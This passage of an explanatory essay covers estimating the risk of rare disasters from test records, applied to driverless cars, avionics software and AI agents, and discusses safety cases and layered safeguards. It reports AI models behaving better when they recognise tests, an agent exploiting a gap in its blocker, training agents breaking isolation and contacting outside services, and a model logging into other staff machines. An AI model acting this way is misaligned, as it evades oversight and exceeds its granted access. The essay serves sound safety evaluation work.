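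Its mathematical model treats the payoff of each round as the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, because a single failure can't be undone. An agent with a 99.9% chance in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. In general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help in a fixed share of all rounds or face near-certain catastrophe.

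An agent that asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations can come as close as desired to the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the share of rounds in which it asks shrinks towards zero over time. This guarantee depends on two further assumptions. The first is that an action the mentor recommended in one situation is nearly as safe in another that closely resembles it. The second is that the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn it if mistakes were harmless.

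This approach avoids the central difficulty, because the agent never has to experience a disaster or even a near-violation. But the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor is a guide who has become overconfident after twenty quiet winters, the agent will learn the same overconfidence. The assumption about similar situations also fails on a slope like the skier's. Two places there can look identical but have very different snow underneath, and an agent that doesn't notice the difference has no reason to ask the mentor for help.

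Leading AI developers publish little about the rewards they use in training, so outsiders mostly can't tell whether the developers penalise near-violations, cap average harm or give extra weight to the worst outcomes. It is easier to observe whether a system asks for help. Several commercial coding agents ask the user for approval before they run certain commands, although users can often switch this off.

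Users who approve an agent's requests also get sparse feedback. If one request in 500 is dangerous, a user who approves everything without reading it will usually see hundreds of harmless results first, and each one makes reading the requests seem like a waste of time. A company could address this the same way as the agent's problem, by mixing in test requests that a careful user should refuse and telling the user immediately when they approve one. If one request in every 20 were a test, a user who approved everything would have a 92% chance of approving at least one test in the first 50 requests.

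## Judging safety from training and test records

Somebody has to decide whether a trained system is safe enough to use, however carefully its designers chose the rewards. The main evidence is often a log of many runs without a disaster. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent harmless runs support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per run. If a company ran the system a million times a day, a risk just under that limit would still mean almost a thousand disasters a day.

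A developer who relies only on counting harmless test runs needs 3N of them to show that N uses will cause less than one disaster on average.

### The mileage of driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to cars. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

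3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had published 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. If there had been no deaths, that distance would have been enough to show a death rate below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is roughly twice the human rate. The fleet has probably now passed 275 million miles, since reaching that total by December 2026 required an average of about 2.4 million miles a week, already its pace in the summer of 2025.

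But the record includes a death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. With one death, the bound becomes about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, and the distance needed rises to 435 million miles. An evaluator could leave out crashes that the driverless car didn't cause, but would have to leave the same kind of crash out of the human rate too. That would lower the human rate and also raise the distance needed.

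The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. If the human death rate on the taxis' streets were half the national rate, the taxis would need twice the mileage to show that they match it.

### Failure rates too low to test

Safety-critical software in airliners often has to meet a standard of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot show that software meets this standard. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need about 340 years.

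Running two programs side by side, so that the system fails only if both do, doesn't get around this. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if even 1% of one program's failures have a cause that also brings down the other, both fail about once in a million hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers can't just assume independence, and that testing for it takes as long as testing the whole system. In earlier experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict.

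Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A program that has run for a year has an even chance of lasting another year, and about a 1% chance of lasting another century. The claim was only that a test record can't establish that such programs are safe enough, not that they are dangerous.

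The assessor in that calculation knows nothing except the test record. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a later method that Littlewood and Strigini helped to develop, adds other evidence, such as a proof that part of the program is correct. Most assessors can't honestly state a complete prior, so the method requires only one or two beliefs. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

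Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault at all, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. Let x be the chance that a faulty program would survive t hours. After t hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

The worst case is x ≈ 0.49, and even then the result is 97%, compared with 50% for the assessor who had no opinion.

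Few people would believe that a neural network has no dangerous faults. For cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the method that doesn't require belief in perfection. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure, before any road tests, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The worst prior that fits this belief puts 90% of the weight at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. The car then needs 76 million miles without a death to make the assessor 95% sure that it is no worse than a human driver, instead of the 275 million required by the rule of three. If the assessor was only 50% sure at the start, the car needs 300 million miles, which is more than under the rule of three.

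The saving of almost 200 million miles comes entirely from the assessor's starting belief, so the assessor needs a good reason to hold that belief. Engineers who have written and checked every rule in a program may have such a reason. A good reason is harder to find for a neural network, because nobody wrote its rules.

### What breaks the bound for an AI system

If an agent completes a million training runs without a disaster, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 in a million on the risk per run. Several things can make that figure far too low.

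The runs may not be independent, just as a skier's days within one spell of weather are not. If they consist of 2,000 tasks, each repeated 500 times, and the task almost entirely decides whether a disaster happens, the million runs count as only about 2,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the disaster rate is 1.5 in 1,000.

Training also changes the agent. If only the last 20,000 runs came from a policy close to the final one, only those runs count toward the bound, which is then 1.5 in 10,000. Earlier runs are still relevant if the policy changed little, but a late change can introduce a new danger. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent, for instance, behaved well for most of 16 million frames before it found the spot where its Blocker failed. Developers also fix the failures they find, and the tests that exposed a failure are then a poor check on the new version, because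 the developer has made sure it passes them.

A log may also show no harm because the safeguards worked. If an agent attempts something disastrous once in 10,000 runs and its isolation stops 999 attempts in 1,000, the chance of a million runs without harm is 90%. If somebody then removes the isolation, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000 per run. Developers do loosen isolation as a model moves into use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's newest models work in isolation during research, but once staff start using them, the models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

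Records may not carry over from one model to the next, either. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break into it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its head had expected it to hold for much longer.

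Twelve successes in twelve attempts put GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success above 78% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The older model's failures were good evidence about that model but almost no evidence about its successors. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results show the models' capabilities but not how they would behave in public use.

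Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 100,000 of a million harmless test runs are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound is ten times higher. If the model recognises every test, the log gives no information about ordinary use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, but making the tests more realistic might. OpenAI, for example, replays records of its own programmers' work with its coding tool, Codex, partly to see how a new model tends to behave.

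### Searching for failures

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than the agent's entire training.

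Failures this rare are hard to learn from, so the researchers turned to earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen much more often and in similar situations. They used those falls to train a second network to predict how dangerous each starting position was. The tester then drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted danger, and repeated this until the agent failed.

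Finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are. To estimate that from tests concentrated on dangerous situations, the tester has to reweight the results, as designers do with simulated disasters. Suppose 1% of starting positions are hard, the agent fails in one hard start out of 100, and it never fails in the others. The true risk is 1 in 10,000. A thousand random tests have only a 10% chance of including a failure. If half of the thousand tests use hard starts, the tester should see about five failures. Hard starts are now 50 times as common as they should be, so each failure counts as 1/50, and the estimate is

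5 × (1/50) / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000.

This correction is called *importance sampling*. The table shows how many episodes Uesato and colleagues needed with and without the second network.

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving (median) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the risk to within a factor of three, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
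| Estimate the risk to within a factor of three, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The gain is much smaller for estimating the risk, because the tester then has to cover every kind of failure instead of finding just one.

The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 never failed, so a developer would have had no way to choose between them. Guided testing exposed the weaker ones and led to a version more than three times as reliable.

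The method assumes that the final agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its earlier versions, only less often. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the second network will direct the tests to the wrong situations. A simpler method in the same study, which replayed the situations in which the agent had failed during training, was more prone to this problem. It often worked well, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others.

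### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. An ordinary test log records only which of the two happened. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also measures how likely the harmful answer was, which it calls the query's *elicitation probability*. This measurement reveals near misses, such as a harmless answer to a query with a 10% elicitation probability.

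They then forecast how risky the worst query would be among many more queries than they had tested:

1. Take a sample of, say, 1,000 queries and measure the elicitation probability of each.
2. Pick out the ten highest.
3. Fit a line to how quickly the probability rises as queries become rarer, on a suitable logarithmic scale.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries that the model will get in use.

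Suppose, for example, that the top 1% of the 1,000 test queries begins at a 10⁻⁶ probability of a harmful answer and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. Under this method, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries, here from 6 to 4. It should therefore shrink by another third to 2.67 for 10,000 queries, and to 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing a harmful answer, although the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have produced none.

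Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's 2024 models, using queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries by fitting a line to the worst ten in the sample. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

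So using the method is much better than relying on a clean log, but a developer would have to leave a wide margin for error. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, which might differ in another sample.

The overall risk depends on the number of queries as well as on how risky the worst one is. If half a million queries each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 39% chance that at least one does.

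The tests also covered power-seeking and attempts to avoid being switched off, but they used multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent. The forecasts assumed that the test queries came from the same source as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that people find new uses for it. A developer also has to name the harmful behaviour in advance to measure how likely it is.

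### Estimates from a model's internals

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small language model would produce a particular output that was too rare to appear in random tests. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the output and then corrects the estimate for that search. Another fits a curve to the scores that the model computes for possible outputs and uses the curve's tail to estimate the chance of the rare one. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

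Such estimates are useful partly because conditions may change after testing. An output that is nearly impossible on the test inputs can become common on other inputs, so a developer would like to find it and train it away while it is still rare.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs that occur between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

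One method it examines uses *activations*, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next word. The method splits each activation into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder, then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of them extreme enough to produce the rare output.

This works only if the two parts vary independently. The method first transforms the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be extreme together. Suppose the rare output needs an extreme value of both parts, and each is extreme in 1 input out of 1,000. Recombining the parts gives an estimate of 1 in a million. If a tenth of the inputs with one extreme value also have the other, the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate. Butler and Finelli's objection to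 multiplying the failure rates of two programs applies here.

The rare output in these experiments is a single *token*, a word or part of one. A disaster caused by an agent could involve hundreds of steps, and many different sequences of steps could lead to the same harm. That makes it much harder to define the disaster as an output and estimate its probability.

### When near-violations help

Counting near-violations can help an evaluator too. If every disaster begins with a near-violation, the risk of disaster is the rate of near-violations times the share that become disasters.

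Suppose 100,000 runs contain 40 near-violations and no disaster. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 30 in a million on the risk of disaster per run. But if the evaluator also counts near-violations, and knows from other evidence that one in 1,000 becomes a disaster, the best estimate is 0.4 in a million and the 95% upper bound is about 0.5 in a million, almost 60 times lower.

Nearly all of this gain disappears if the evaluator has to use the same log to estimate the share of near-violations that become disasters. None of the 40 near-violations became a disaster, which shows only that the share is below about 7%. Multiplying that 7% by the upper bound on the rate of near-violations gives a risk of up to 37 in a million, which is no better than the bound from ignoring near-violations.

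Not knowing the share of near-violations that become disasters matters less when comparing two versions of an agent. If the share is the same for both, half as many near-violations means half the risk. But the share can change between versions. Suppose the old version commits 40 near-violations in 100,000 runs, and one in 1,000 of them becomes a disaster. The new version commits only 20, but is capable enough that one in 100 becomes a disaster. The risk per run has risen fivefold, from 0.4 to 2 in a million, even though the count has halved. An agent that has learned to hide its near-violations would also have a lower count.

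For each serious incident at a nuclear power station, the American nuclear regulator uses a detailed model of the plant to estimate the chance that the incident would have gone on to damage the reactor core. This works because engineers know which pumps and valves would have had to fail next. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's small violations turn into large ones, and there have been too few disasters to estimate from experience how often this happens.

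### Safety cases and risk reports

A clean log is not enough by itself to show that a system is safe, so some developers have begun to make a broader argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough. A log of harmless runs can be part of such an argument, but the developer also has to explain why the log applies to the planned use.

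In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests its behaviour, partly by replaying old work records. Before public release, it reviews the alerts that the model set off during staff use. Those alerts are better evidence than training runs because they come from real work, but staff rarely try to make a model do harm, as some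 members of the public will.

The company relies on four layers of protection: the model's good behaviour, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If each layer fails once in 100 dangerous situations and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million. But if a single cause defeats all of them once in 10,000 situations, the combined failure rate is about once in 10,000. Such causes are plausible, since a model skilled enough to break out of isolation may also be able to avoid a monitor. In the July breach, agents used one internal service both as a message board and as a route to the internet.

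In a later, more encouraging incident on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run didn't stop until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now stops a run automatically when it detects internet access. The incident shows that monitoring can detect an escape when isolation fails, but not how often it does, because any escape the monitor missed wouldn't be in the record.

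Records of earlier models also count as evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses them in its risk assessments, along with tests, post-release monitoring and incident investigations. Earlier records are most useful when a new model differs little from the old one. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the institute's network was too large for Sol's records to be as useful in judging Astra.

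Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 also combined several kinds of evidence. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, based on tests of the model's behaviour, limits to how well the model could hide its reasoning, and the company's own safeguards. Each kind of evidence covers some of the gaps in the others, though the behaviour tests would be weaker evidence if the model recognised them as tests.

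Developers can also use old failures to test new safeguards. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved while staff were using it, this time with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew of, but like Uesato and colleagues' replay of old failures, it can't reveal new kinds.

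In one of the missed cases, a model noticed that something it expected to find was gone. It began logging in to the same employee's other running machines, and tried but failed to get into colleagues' machines. How serious this was depends on why the attempt failed. If access controls would have stopped the model every time, the colleagues' machines were safe, but if the attempt failed only because of how those machines happened to be set up that day, the same act could do real damage on another day.
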